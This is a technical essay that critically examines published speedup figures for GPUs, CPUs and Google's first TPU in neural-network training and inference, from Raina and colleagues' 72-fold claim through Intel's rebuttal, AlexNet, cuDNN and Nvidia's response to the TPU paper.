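A graphics card has its own memory, and copying data into it can take longer than the arithmetic. Raina and colleagues give the example of multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, which took 20 milliseconds, only 0.5% of it spent on computation. Their point about copying holds, but the percentage can't be right. The multiplication takes 2 billion operations, which would need at least 3.2 milliseconds, or 16% of the total, even at the card's peak of 622 billion operations per second. They reduced copying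 by keeping the weights on the card throughout training and sending the examples over in large chunks. The speedups above include transfer time.

### Intel's comparison

By 2010 many papers had reported that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times as fast as CPUs. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), Lee, Kim and colleagues, all at Intel, suspected that most of these papers compared carefully tuned GPU code with poorly tuned CPU code. They ran well-tuned versions of 14 kernels, small programs that each do one core computation, on both kinds of chip. The GPU was again a GTX 280, and the CPU was an Intel Core i7-960 with four cores at 3.2 GHz.

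On average the GPU was 2.5 times as fast. The results varied a lot between kernels:

| Kernel | Core i7-960 | GTX 280 | GPU compared with CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (billion operations per second) | 94 | 364 | 3.9× |
| Convolution (million pixels per second) | 1,250 | 3,500 | 2.8× |
| Fluid simulation (million lookups per second) | 85 | 426 | 5.0× |
| Collision detection (frames per second) | 67 | 1,020 | 15× |
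| Sorting (million elements per second) | 250 | 198 | 0.8× |

The 2.5 is a geometric mean, the 14th root of the product of the 14 ratios. The ordinary average is 3.6 because the high ratio for collision detection raises it. Neither number matters much for neural networks, because both include tasks that networks don't perform, such as sorting and collision detection. The relevant results are matrix multiplication, at 3.9 times, and perhaps convolution, at 2.8. Convolution slides a small filter across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Image-recognition networks do this too, but they add up the results over many input channels, whereas Intel's kernel was the simpler version that photo software uses to blur or sharpen images.

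Lee and colleagues could explain most of the ratios from the hardware specifications. The GPU had 4.7 times the CPU's memory bandwidth, and the two kernels that depended purely on bandwidth ran 5.0 and 5.3 times as fast on it. Its peak arithmetic speed was three to six times the CPU's, depending on whether a kernel could use combined multiply-add instructions. The speedup for matrix multiplication was in the lower part of that range, and the speedup for convolution was just below it.

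An earlier study had claimed a 114-fold GPU speedup for the fluid simulation. Lee and colleagues reduced the gap to fivefold by spreading the CPU version over all four cores, rearranging its data in memory and using vector instructions. The i7-960's vector instructions handle four numbers at a time, so a program that runs on one core and handles one number at a time uses a sixteenth of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Comparing a GPU with such a program makes a fourfold advantage look about 60-fold.

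### Objections to the Intel study

Intel sold CPUs and had no competitive GPU, so it had an interest in the result. The blogger mrb points this out in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* and suspects that Intel's engineers spent more effort on the CPU code. That seems unlikely to have mattered for matrix multiplication, at least, because Lee and colleagues ran Nvidia's own matrix library on the GPU. They also left out the time for copying data to and from the card, which favours the GPU.

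A better objection is that the chips were of different ages. The GTX 280 came out in June 2008 and the i7-960 in October 2009. Nvidia raised this objection in its reply, according to mrb. The age gap mattered because GPUs were improving fast. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) found in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* that their training program ran two to three times faster on the newer GTX 480 than on a GTX 285, a close relative of the GTX 280. If matrix multiplication gained as much, the ratio of 3.9 would become 8 to 12. That estimate is probably a little high, because the newer card also had a cache that helped code nobody had tuned by hand.

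The blogger also complained that Lee and colleagues ignored price. An AMD graphics card, the HD 5870, cost about $390 against $570 for the i7-960, and its peak arithmetic speed was 4.37 times that of the GTX 280. Multiplying 2.5 by 4.37 and dividing by the price ratio of 0.684 gives 16 times the performance per dollar. This assumes that the AMD card would run every kernel 4.37 times as fast as the GTX 280, but memory bandwidth limited several kernels, and a higher arithmetic peak wouldn't have sped those up. The calculation also leaves out the price of the rest of the computer. Still, the objection was fair, and accounting for price clearly increases the GPU's advantage.

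Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues argued in *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms* that the dispute mixed up two questions. A developer of medical imaging software wants to know what a new chip will let them do, starting from their existing program. If that program runs on one CPU core and the new GPU version is 50 times as fast, the developer has gained a factor of 50 and doesn't need to know whether a rewrite for the CPU would have gained a factor of 15. Chip designers do need to know that, along with each chip's manufacturing process, area and power consumption, so that they can separate the effect of a better design from that of a newer manufacturing process.

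Anderson and colleagues found that Intel's paper fell short of the second standard. It didn't mention that the GPU used a 65-nanometre process and the CPU a 45-nanometre one, and it gave neither chip's area or power. It also left out the input data for kernels whose speed depends heavily on it. For multiplying sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros, Anderson and colleagues cite a case where a different storage layout made the same GPU 35 times as fast. Dense matrix multiplication, the operation that neural networks rely on, is much less sensitive to such choices. But without power figures, readers can't convert the GPU's 3.9-fold lead in that operation into performance per watt. Intel's paper does give transistor counts, 1.4 billion for the GPU and 0.7 billion for the CPU, so the GPU's lead per transistor was only about a factor of two.

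One of their examples still supports Intel's range. A group working on speech recognition tuned its program separately for a Core i7 and a GTX 280, choosing a different algorithm for each. Compared with a single CPU core, four cores were 3.4 times as fast and the GPU was 10.5 times as fast. A developer could truthfully report the tenfold gain over one core, but a chip designer comparing the GPU with all four cores would find it only about three times as fast.

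### How 72 times becomes 4

The speeds of Raina and colleagues' chips can be estimated from their running times, and these estimates explain the 72.6-fold speedup. Training a restricted Boltzmann machine takes five matrix products for each batch of examples. The first three compute the hidden neurons from the data, reconstruct the data from the hidden neurons, and compute the hidden neurons again from the reconstruction. The other two measure how strongly each input and each hidden neuron were active together, one before the reconstruction and one after, and the program uses the difference to change the weights.

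Each product takes one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per weight per example, so the five products together take ten. The largest network had 45.1 million weights, so a million examples took about 451 trillion operations. The GPU finished in 1,726 seconds, averaging 261 billion operations per second, or 42% of its peak of 622 billion. The CPU took 125,381 seconds, averaging 3.6 billion operations per second, or 7% of its peak of about 51 billion (two cores, each doing four multiplications and four additions per cycle, at 3.16 billion cycles per second).

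The same calculation for the other networks gives these estimates:

| Network | GPU (billion operations per second) | CPU (billion operations per second) | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million weights | 153 | 11.9 | 12.9× |
| 4.2 million weights | 228 | 14.0 | 16.2× |
| 36.9 million weights | 268 | 3.9 | 68.0× |
| 45.1 million weights | 261 | 3.6 | 72.6× |
| Overlapping patches, 28 million weights | 83 | 8.8 | 9.4× |
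| Overlapping patches, 54 million weights | 83 | 8.2 | 10.1× |

As the network grew from 4.2 to 45.1 million weights, the GPU's speedup over the CPU rose from 16 to 72 times, almost entirely because the CPU became nearly four times slower. The GPU became only 15% faster. Raina and colleagues thought that large networks showed the biggest speedups because large matrices suit a GPU, which is true of the step from the smallest network to the next.

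It isn't clear why the CPU slowed down so much. Memory bandwidth alone doesn't explain it, because the weights took up about 180 megabytes and the CPU spent 24 seconds on each batch of 192 examples, long enough to read all the weights many times. The program may have accessed them in an inefficient order. Running a well-regarded library on both cores didn't guarantee that the CPU would work near its limit.

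Raina and colleagues don't name the CPU or give the number format. The estimate of the CPU's peak assumes it had the same four-number vector instructions as the i7-960. The GPU must have used 32-bit numbers, because its peak with 64-bit numbers was 78 billion operations per second, well below the 261 billion it is estimated to have reached. If the CPU used 64-bit numbers, its peak was about 25 billion and it ran at 14% of that instead of 7%. That would still be poor, and part of the speedup would come from the number format.

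These estimates account for the difference between the two studies' results. In Intel's test, the i7-960 CPU reached 92% of its peak speed in matrix multiplication, about 13 times the share that Raina and colleagues' CPU reached, and its peak speed was twice as high. The GTX 280 GPU ran 1.4 times as fast in Intel's test, which only multiplied matrices, as in Raina and colleagues'. Dividing Raina and colleagues' speedup of 72.6 by 13 and by 2, then multiplying by 1.4, gives Intel's speedup of 3.9.

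If the dual-core CPU had also reached 92% of its peak, the speedup on the largest network would have been 5.6 times. That is a lower bound, since a real training program does more than multiply matrices. If the CPU had kept up the 14 billion operations per second it reached on the 4.2-million-weight network, the speedup would have been 19 times. So the hardware itself probably accounted for a factor of 6 to 19 in the 72-fold speedup.

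All of these figures are for large batches. In live inference, where users are waiting and batches are small, Google later measured only a small lead for a GPU over a CPU.

### Training on graphics cards

Researchers who wanted to train bigger networks mostly compared the GPU with the CPU program they already had and then used the GPU, like the application developers that Anderson and colleagues describe.

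Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported some of the largest speedups, between 95 and 115 times. They trained convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding learned filters across them. A GTX 285 GPU took 34 milliseconds per training image, and a Core i7-940 CPU took 3,752. But the CPU program used only one of the chip's four cores, and perfect use of all four would have cut the speedup to between 24 and 29 times. If the compiler also hadn't used vector instructions, the gap between fully used chips might have been only six or seven times, similar to the estimate for Raina and colleagues' machine.

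Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) were aware of this kind of objection. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they noted that vector instructions could speed up the CPU by a factor of at most four, "which is not enough". Splitting the work over several cores was also difficult, because their method adjusted the weights after every image, so each step had to wait for the one before. Their GTX 280 did the main training work 40 times as fast as the CPU.

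The GPU was also inefficient when the weights were adjusted after every image. The group reports up to 5 billion weight updates per second. At about six operations per update, that is 30 billion operations per second, or 5% of the card's peak. The rate was this low because handling one image at a time has low operational intensity, meaning few operations for each byte moved to or from memory. A GPU could therefore be 40 times as fast as a CPU while using a small fraction of its peak arithmetic speed, and the speedup had as much to do with memory bandwidth as with arithmetic.

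The best network misread only 35 of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, and beat every published result, including those of much more elaborate methods. It was an old-fashioned network trained with a decades-old algorithm. Training took just under five days. On a CPU, at a fortieth of the speed, it would have taken about six months, and perhaps nobody would have tested whether such a simple method worked.

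A year later the same group, Cireşan and colleagues, moved to convolutional networks and newer cards. They measured GPU speedups of 10 times for small networks, which fit in the CPU's cache, and 60 times for large ones. Their CPU program used a more precise number format than the GPU version, which may explain some of the speedup. They used the extra speed to repeat experiments. When they trained one large network 100 times from different random starting weights, the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 3.7%, so a single run could have been badly misleading. Each run took about five passes through the data. At 35 minutes per pass, 100 runs take about 12 days on one GPU. On the CPU, at more than 35 hours per pass, they would have taken about two years.

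### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet in 2012 on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It had 60 million weights. A variant won that year's ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (An error here means that the right label wasn't among the network's five best guesses.)

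Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network on two GTX 580 cards in five to six days. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half the neurons on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. While the GPUs trained on one batch of images, the CPU prepared distorted copies of the images for the next batch, so this step added no training time.

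Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton never timed AlexNet on a CPU, so their paper gives no speedup figure, but other measurements allow a rough estimate. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues measured an overclocked GTX 580 multiplying matrices at 1,221 billion operations per second. Two such cards would be 26 times as fast as the i7-960 in Lee and colleagues' test. If both kinds of chip ran AlexNet at the same fraction of their matrix multiplication speed, a perfectly tuned program on one i7-960 would have needed between four and five months to train the network. About 26 such CPUs could in principle have matched the two cards, but only if the program divided the work among them without losses.

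A single training run of four or five months would have been possible, but Krizhevsky trained AlexNet repeatedly. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) reports that he spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom. In a year, he would have had time for about 60 runs of six days each, but only two of five months.

Hsu credits the result to the combination of deep networks, large datasets and GPUs, and ImageNet had existed only since 2009. The choice of max(0, x) as the neurons' output function also mattered. In a test on a smaller network, it cut the number of training steps to a sixth of what the older standard function needed. This gain from changing one formula is as large as some of the estimates above for the hardware advantage of a GPU over a well-used CPU.

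Krizhevsky and colleagues also released their GPU code, so anyone with a similar card could build on it. They wrote that their results would improve if they waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. A research group using ordinary graphics cards could plan on faster GPUs because manufacturers kept releasing them whether or not anyone used them for AI.

### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve GPUs

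Around the time AlexNet was trained, Google was trying to scale up training with CPUs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion weights on still frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The frames were unlabelled, yet one neuron came to respond to human faces and another to cats. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. The network was so large that Le and colleagues split each copy across 169 machines. They trained five copies in parallel, which exchanged weight changes through a set of central servers.

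Adam Coates and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPUs the following year. Andrew Ng co-authored both papers, and Quoc Le, the lead author of the Google paper, helped reproduce the results.

 

Their system had three machines with four GTX 680 cards each. It trained a network of 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days, and its best neuron distinguished faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 82% for Google's.

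Twelve GPUs had replaced 16,000 CPU cores, or more than 1,300 cores per GPU, a ratio too large for any difference between the chips to explain. If Google's cores were about as fast as those of an i7-960, 16,000 of them could multiply matrices at around 376 trillion operations per second. Coates and colleagues measured 700 to 885 billion operations per second per GPU for their main computations, or about 10 trillion for all twelve. On this rough estimate, Google's cluster had nearly 40 times the arithmetic capacity of the GPU system but took about as long. The two training procedures differed in detail, but not by enough to explain this gap.

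Communication is the most likely cause. Machines that share a neural network have to exchange numbers constantly. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying 250 million weights over ordinary Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds, while a GPU can process an image in milliseconds. They bought a much faster connection, InfiniBand, and divided the work so that each GPU handled one region of the image and mostly needed data from its neighbours. Because each GPU did so much arithmetic, the whole neural network fitted on three machines and far less data had to travel between machines, a benefit that no chip-to-chip comparison captures.

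Speed also depended on good code. Their first version of the main computation reached 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then changed the network slightly so that groups of neurons took input from the same part of the image. This turned the computation into ordinary matrix multiplication and made it more than twice as fast.

With 16 machines, Coates and colleagues could train a network of 11 billion weights in about three days. It was slightly worse at recognising faces than the smaller network, and they concluded that researchers still had to work out how to use networks of that size. This was part of their case for cheap hardware. Few groups could borrow 1,000 machines from Google, but many could afford a handful of servers with gaming cards, so more groups could look for a design that made use of the scale.

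### cuDNN

Until 2014, training a network efficiently on a GPU required someone like Krizhevsky, who was unusually good at making code run fast on graphics cards. Code tuned for one generation of GPUs could also run poorly on the next, so the work went out of date. Nvidia addressed these problems with cuDNN, a standalone library of the main neural-network operations that other software can call. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) describes how the library works.

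cuDNN mainly works by turning convolution into matrix multiplication, which Nvidia had already tuned heavily. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels, a program can copy every 3 × 3 patch of an image into a column of one matrix and write each filter as a row of another. Multiplying the two matrices then applies all the filters at once. Because the patches overlap, the first matrix contains up to nine copies of each pixel and can fill the card's memory. cuDNN therefore creates the copies only in the small memory on the chip, a piece at a time, just before it needs them.

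In 2014, adding Nvidia's cuDNN library to Caffe, a popular program for training networks, made training only 1.36 times as fast on the same GPU. cuDNN ran 0.8 to 2.25 times as fast as Krizhevsky's own updated code, with the biggest advantage for small batches. Its convolutions reached only 23% to 35% of peak performance on a Tesla K40, a GPU for data centres.

The same program did better on a newer card, the GTX 980, where it reached 30% to 51% of peak performance. The GTX 980's peak was only 15% higher than the K40's, but the five layers that Chetlur and colleagues tested ran 47% to 85% faster, so comparing peak performance alone would miss most of the gain.

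cuDNN's convenience probably mattered more to users than its speed. Caffe's users could switch it on with a single setting, and researchers could now train a standard convolutional network without writing any parallel code. By then most entrants in the ImageNet competition were using GPUs. The CPU's defenders had been right that careful programming could close much of the gap, but from 2014 GPU users could get carefully optimized code from a library.

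## Google's measurements of its first TPU

By 2014 GPUs were the usual hardware for training neural networks, but Google was more worried about inference. In 2013 it had projected that voice search could force it to double its data centres. In their conference slides, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) gave a higher estimate of the requirement, at two to three times Google's whole fleet of servers if it used only CPUs.

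Google had discussed special chips since 2006 but decided against them, because the few programs that could have used them ran almost for free on spare servers. Voice search on the projected scale would have needed far more than those servers. The project began with FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured, but the FPGAs available then couldn't compete with GPUs. Google then designed its own chip and had it running within 15 months. The team was still hiring during the design work, and the first chips from the factory needed no corrections, according to *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017).

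The chip's systolic array multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products into 32-bit sums. Its 28 MiB of memory (about 29 million bytes) mostly holds inputs and the results passed between layers. The weights are stored in separate DRAM, which delivers 34 billion bytes per second. Data buffers take up 37% of the chip's area and arithmetic units 30%. The card fits into a disk drive slot, so Google could add it to servers it already owned.

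### Six networks and three chips

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks that Google's services already used. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Two were LSTMs, which process a sequence, such as a sentence, and carry information from each step to the next. The other two were convolutional networks (CNNs). The six included a network for ranking search results, part of Google Translate, an image recogniser and the Go program AlphaGo.

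Google ran the networks on three chips from its data centres: the TPU, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU, and an Nvidia K80 GPU. A K80 card holds two GPU chips, and the figures below are for one chip.

| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, floating-point (trillion operations per second) | 1.3 | 2.8 | none |
| Peak, 8-bit integers (trillion operations per second) | 2.6 | none | 92 |
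| Memory bandwidth (billion bytes per second) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Rated power of the chip | 145 W | 150 W | 75 W |
| Chips per server | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Rated power of the server | 504 W | 1,838 W | 861 W |
| Power of a busy server | 455 W | 991 W | 384 W |

The TPU and GPU servers each include two Haswell CPUs as hosts. The speed comparison charges both accelerators for the time they spend on their host:

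| Network | GPU compared with CPU | TPU compared with CPU | TPU compared with GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 2.5× | 41.0× | 16.7× |
| MLP1 | 0.3× | 18.5× | 60.0× |
| LSTM0 | 0.4× | 3.5× | 8.0× |
| LSTM1 | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.0× |
| CNN0 | 1.6× | 40.3× | 25.4× |
| CNN1 | 2.7× | 71.0× | 26.3× |
| Geometric mean | 1.1× | 14.5× | 13.2× |
| Mean weighted by use | 1.9× | 29.2× | 15.3× |

The TPU's lead over the CPU ranges from almost nothing to 71 times, so the average depends heavily on how it is calculated. The geometric mean counts all six networks equally, while the weighted mean counts each by its share of the TPUs in use in July 2016, when the two MLPs took up 61%, the two LSTMs 29% and the two CNNs 5%. The weighted mean is twice as high, mainly because of MLP0. Google didn't publish the split within each pair, but the weighted mean can only reach 29.2 if MLP0 alone took up more than half of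 the TPUs.

The weighted mean is more useful for Google. Because the weights are shares of TPUs, it approximates how many CPUs Google would have needed to replace an average TPU. A company running mostly LSTMs would have gained far less.

The announcement, *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip* (Jouppi, 2017), described the TPU as "15x to 30x faster than contemporary GPUs and CPUs". The range combines two weighted mean speedups, 15.3 over the GPU and 29.2 over the CPU, and does not express uncertainty.

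The GPU's small lead over the CPU is surprising after the experiments of 2009 to 2014, in which even well-optimized CPU code was several times slower than a GPU. Part of the reason is that this GPU had only 2.2 times the CPU's peak floating-point speed and 3.1 times its memory bandwidth. GPUs had been much faster than CPUs at inference in an academic benchmark called Fathom. Jouppi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Fathom using a four-core desktop CPU, not using vector instructions and setting no limit on response time.

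### Seven milliseconds

MLP0's developers required 99% of requests to get an answer within 7 milliseconds. This limited the batch size, because larger batches are more efficient but take longer to finish.

| | CPU | GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size with the limit | 16 | 16 | 200 |
| Response time with the limit (99th percentile) | 7.2 ms | 6.7 ms | 7.0 ms |
| Inferences per second with the limit | 5,482 | 13,461 | 225,000 |
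| Batch size at highest speed | 64 | 64 | 250 |
| Response time at highest speed (99th percentile) | 21.3 ms | 8.3 ms | 10.0 ms |
| Inferences per second at highest speed | 13,194 | 36,465 | 280,000 |
| Share of highest speed kept under the limit | 42% | 37% | 80% |

The time limit reduced the speed of the CPU and GPU by more than half, and that of the TPU by only a fifth. Under the limit, the TPU ran 225,000 inferences per second, 41 times as many as the CPU and 16.7 times as many as the GPU. Without it, the TPU would have been 21 times as fast as the CPU and 7.7 times as fast as the GPU, so about half of the TPU's advantage on Google's most important network came from the limit.

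The comparison with the GPU is especially sensitive to the response-time limit. If the limit had been 1.3 milliseconds longer, the GPU could have used batches of 64 and run 2.7 times as fast. Only batch sizes of 16 and 64 are listed, but a size in between might also have met the 7-millisecond limit. If response time rises evenly with batch size, the largest such batch would have been about 25 examples. Jouppi and colleagues were more lenient with the CPU, whose response time of 7.2 milliseconds was slightly over the limit.

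Still, the deadline was a real requirement, and it surprised some Google engineers, who in 2014 had expected batches large enough for the TPU to reach its peak speed. The developers of LSTM1 first said that 10 milliseconds would be fast enough, then cut the limit to 7 when they moved to the TPU. The TPU handles deadlines well partly because it runs one task at a time in a fixed order. CPUs and GPUs share their hardware among many tasks and rely on caches that usually, but not always, help, so their slowest responses are harder to control.

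### The memory limit

The TPU had the highest peak speed of the three chips but the slowest memory, which limited its speed on MLP0. At one byte per 8-bit weight, the memory delivered 34 billion weights per second. With a batch of 200, the chip used each weight 200 times, so the memory allowed 200 × 34 billion = 6.8 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 13.6 trillion operations. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion, which is 90% of the speed the memory allowed but only 13% of the chip's peak of 92 trillion. To reach the peak, the chip would have had to use each weight about 1,350 times.

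The same calculation for all six networks, by the roofline model, gives these limits:

| Network | Multiply-accumulates per byte of weights | Limit set by memory (TOPS) | Measured speed (TOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | above the chip's peak | 86.0 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | above the chip's peak | 14.1 |

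Memory bandwidth limited the speed of four of the networks, which used 90% of deployed TPUs. Only CNN0 came close to the chip's peak speed, because a convolutional network uses the same weights at many positions in an image.

LSTM1 reached less than half of its memory limit, partly because its matrices of 600 × 600 weights do not divide evenly into the chip's tiles of 256 × 256. Each matrix needs nine tiles, which cover 768 × 768 cells, so about 39% of the cells hold nothing useful. Loading the nine tiles takes 18 microseconds. A larger grid of 512 × 512 cells would need only four tiles, but each would take four times as long to load, for a total of 32 microseconds.

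CNN1 fell short for other reasons. Four of its layers use each weight only 32 times, and the chip spent about 35% of its time waiting for weights. Even when the grid was working, about half of its cells did no useful work. CNN1 also had the largest speedup over the CPU, at 71 times, and its developers did not consider improving it urgent. Utilisation is a poor guide to how much a user gains from a new chip. Even at 13% of its peak, the TPU ran MLP0 at more than four times the K80's theoretical maximum.

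Faster memory would have sped up the TPU considerably for little extra power. Jouppi and colleagues simulated a TPU with the type of memory used in the K80, which would have raised its bandwidth more than fivefold. Including time spent on the host, average speed rose by a factor of 1.9 (geometric mean) or 3.2 (weighted mean), while the server's rated power rose only from 861 to about 900 watts. Raising the clock speed by 50% made almost no difference. Google attributes the slow memory to the 15-month schedule. According to The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google’s TPU Architecture*, Google thought High Bandwidth Memory, which is even faster and more expensive, was "a little extreme" for an inference chip. The chip had to be cheap and low-power enough to install in data centres worldwide.

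### Performance per watt

Google calculated performance per watt for whole servers, in two ways. The ranges run from the geometric mean to the weighted mean.

| | GPU compared with CPU | TPU compared with CPU | TPU compared with GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the host server's power | 1.2–2.1× | 17–34× | 14–16× |
| Leaving out the host server's power | 1.7–2.9× | 41–83× | 25–29× |

The weighted figures follow from the ratings above. Four TPUs, each 29.2 times as fast as a CPU, do the work of about 117 CPUs. A plain server has two CPUs, so the TPU server is 58 times as fast. It is rated at 1.71 times the power, which gives it 34 times the performance per watt (58 ÷ 1.71). Subtracting the host's 504 watts leaves 357 watts for the TPUs, which raises the ratio to about 83.

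Google's announcement used the larger figures, 29 and 83, which it rounded to "30x to 80x". *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) still gives 30 times for GPUs and 80 times for CPUs, without mentioning the host. The way Google presented the results has also confused readers. IEEE Spectrum's *Google Details Tensor Chip Powers* gives 83 as the TPU's lead over a GPU, but it is the lead over a CPU.

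Leaving out the host makes sense for a company that already has servers with spare capacity and wants to know what adding TPUs will cost. Google used this measure to justify making the chip. But it favours the TPU, because the baseline includes the CPU server's memory and other parts, while the TPU figure excludes them even though the TPU uses them too. The range of 17 to 34 is more appropriate for a company that also has to buy the servers.

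Both calculations use rated power, which gives the TPU a smaller lead than measured power does. A busy TPU server drew 384 watts, less than a busy server without TPUs, because the TPUs took over much of the CPUs' work. With measured power for busy servers, the TPU's weighted lead in performance per watt, including the host, rises from 34 times to 69 times over the CPU and from 16 times to 20 times over the GPU. A separate measurement on CNN0 supports this. Adding four TPUs to a server made it 80 times as fast and raised its power by less than 20%, so its performance per watt rose to at least 67 times the original.

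These results are for busy chips, but Google's servers are fully busy less than 10% of the time. The TPU saves little power at lower loads because Google left out many energy-saving features to meet the schedule. Running CNN0 at a tenth of full load, the TPU drew 88% of its full-load power, while the CPU drew 56% of its own. At that load, the TPU's efficiency lead over the CPU would be about a third smaller.

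### Integers against floating point

The TPU worked with 8-bit integers, while the CPU and GPU worked with floating-point numbers. IEEE Spectrum objected that Google had compared an inference chip with chips that were more precise than inference requires. Google couldn't have tested the GPU, a K80, with 8-bit arithmetic because the chip didn't support it. The CPU supported it, but using it well took a lot of programming, and Google had 8-bit CPU results for only one network.

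On that network, 8-bit arithmetic made the CPU about 3.5 times as fast. The gain exceeded the doubling in peak speed, probably because 8-bit weights also need only a quarter of the memory bandwidth. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that if all six networks gained as much, the TPU's lead in performance per watt, excluding the host's power, would fall from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. The same correction would reduce the lead including the host's power from 17–34 times to about 5–10, and the lead in speed from 14.5–29.2 times to about 4–8.

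This large correction rests on a single network, but it is the best available estimate of how much the design itself contributed. The rest of the gain comes from the number format, which a CPU could also have used with better software. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, which Jouppi and colleagues published four years later, also states that some inference tasks need floating point. The first TPU could not accelerate those tasks.

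*A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, the later version of Google's paper, gives five reasons for the TPU's lead: a single processor that can meet deadlines, a large two-dimensional grid, systolic data flow, 8-bit integers, and the omission of features that neural networks don't use. Google never measured their effects separately, so apart from the CPU's 8-bit result, there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

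### The choice of GPU and networks

Nvidia released the K80 in November 2014, according to AIwire's *Google Pulls Back the Covers on Its First Machine Learning Chip* (2017), only months before the first TPUs went into use. Both used a 28-nanometre process, but the K80 used the Kepler design, which was much older than the card itself. Google ruled out the next generation, Maxwell, because Maxwell chips didn't check their internal memory for errors. With so many servers, Google couldn't accept chips that might silently corrupt results.

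Google also turned off the K80's Boost mode, which raises the clock from 560 MHz to as much as 875 MHz. With it on, Google would have had to provide enough power and cooling for every card to run boosted all the time, and so would have put fewer cards in each server. When Jouppi and colleagues tested Boost mode on LSTM1, the GPU ran 1.4 times as fast but drew 1.3 times the power, so its performance per watt rose by a factor of only 1.1. If every network gained as much speed, the TPU would be 9–11 times as fast as the GPU instead of 13–15 times.

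The choice of networks is harder to judge because Jouppi and colleagues describe the six as 95% of Google's inference load in one place and as 95% of TPU use in another. If only the second description is correct, the sample may favour the TPU, because developers had less reason to move a network to the TPU if it would run badly there.

All but one of the paper's more than 70 authors had worked on the chip, and nobody outside Google could repeat the tests, which used the company's private programs and data centres. The paper does include several results that make the TPU look worse, including those for LSTM1, the power drawn at light load and the CPU's 8-bit speed. It also used real services with real deadlines, which few hardware studies did at the time. At the field's main conference in 2016, all nine papers on chips for neural networks studied CNNs, which made up only 5% of Google's load.

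### Nvidia's reply

Five days after Google's announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded on the company's blog. As Tyson (2017) reports in *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison*, Huang wrote that Nvidia had never optimised Kepler for deep learning, and that the newer P40 GPU was 26 times as fast as the K80 at inference. Google had reported that the TPU was 13 times as fast as the K80, so the P40 appeared to be twice as fast as the TPU.

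The P40 supports 8-bit integers. NVIDIA's *New Pascal GPUs Accelerate Inference in the Data Center* lists a peak of 47 TOPS, a rated power of 250 watts and a memory bandwidth of 346 billion bytes per second, ten times the TPU's. Nvidia's chart could therefore be read as favoring either chip. Tyson noted that the P40 did twice as many inferences per second as the TPU, while De Maesschalck (2017), in *NVIDIA CEO responds to Google TPU performance claims*, concluded from the peak speeds that the TPU was still almost twice as fast.

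Neither reading is a fair test. Justin Johnson, then a doctoral student at Stanford, also used the specifications to calculate that the TPU was 1.9 times as fast as the P40 and 6.5 times as energy-efficient, according to The Register's *Revealed* (2017). But the TPU reached only 13% of its peak on MLP0. The P40, with its faster memory, could do up to 11 trillion operations per second on the same network with batches of 16, and up to 44 trillion with batches of 64. Which chip was faster would depend on the largest batch the P40 could finish in 7 milliseconds, a figure nobody published.

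Nvidia's factor of two compares speedups on different kinds of networks. Nvidia measured the P40's 26-fold speedup over the K80 on GoogLeNet, a CNN for recognising images, with a time limit of 10 milliseconds, according to The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* The TPU's 13-fold speedup is an average over six networks, most of which aren't CNNs. On Google's two CNNs, the TPU was 25 and 26 times as fast as the K80. On CNNs, the P40 and the TPU are therefore about equally fast, but the P40 is rated at 3.3 times the power. This is a rough estimate, since the networks and time limits were similar but not the same, and Nvidia may have set up the K80 differently.

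Within two years, a GPU had roughly caught up with the TPU's speed on one kind of network. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU* names 8-bit arithmetic as perhaps the main reason. It also credits better software and the move from a 28- to a 16-nanometre process, which it says roughly doubled performance per watt. If that is right, much of the TPU's original speed lead over the GPU came from a number format that Nvidia could add to its own chips. The TPU kept more of its lead in energy efficiency, even though it used the older process.

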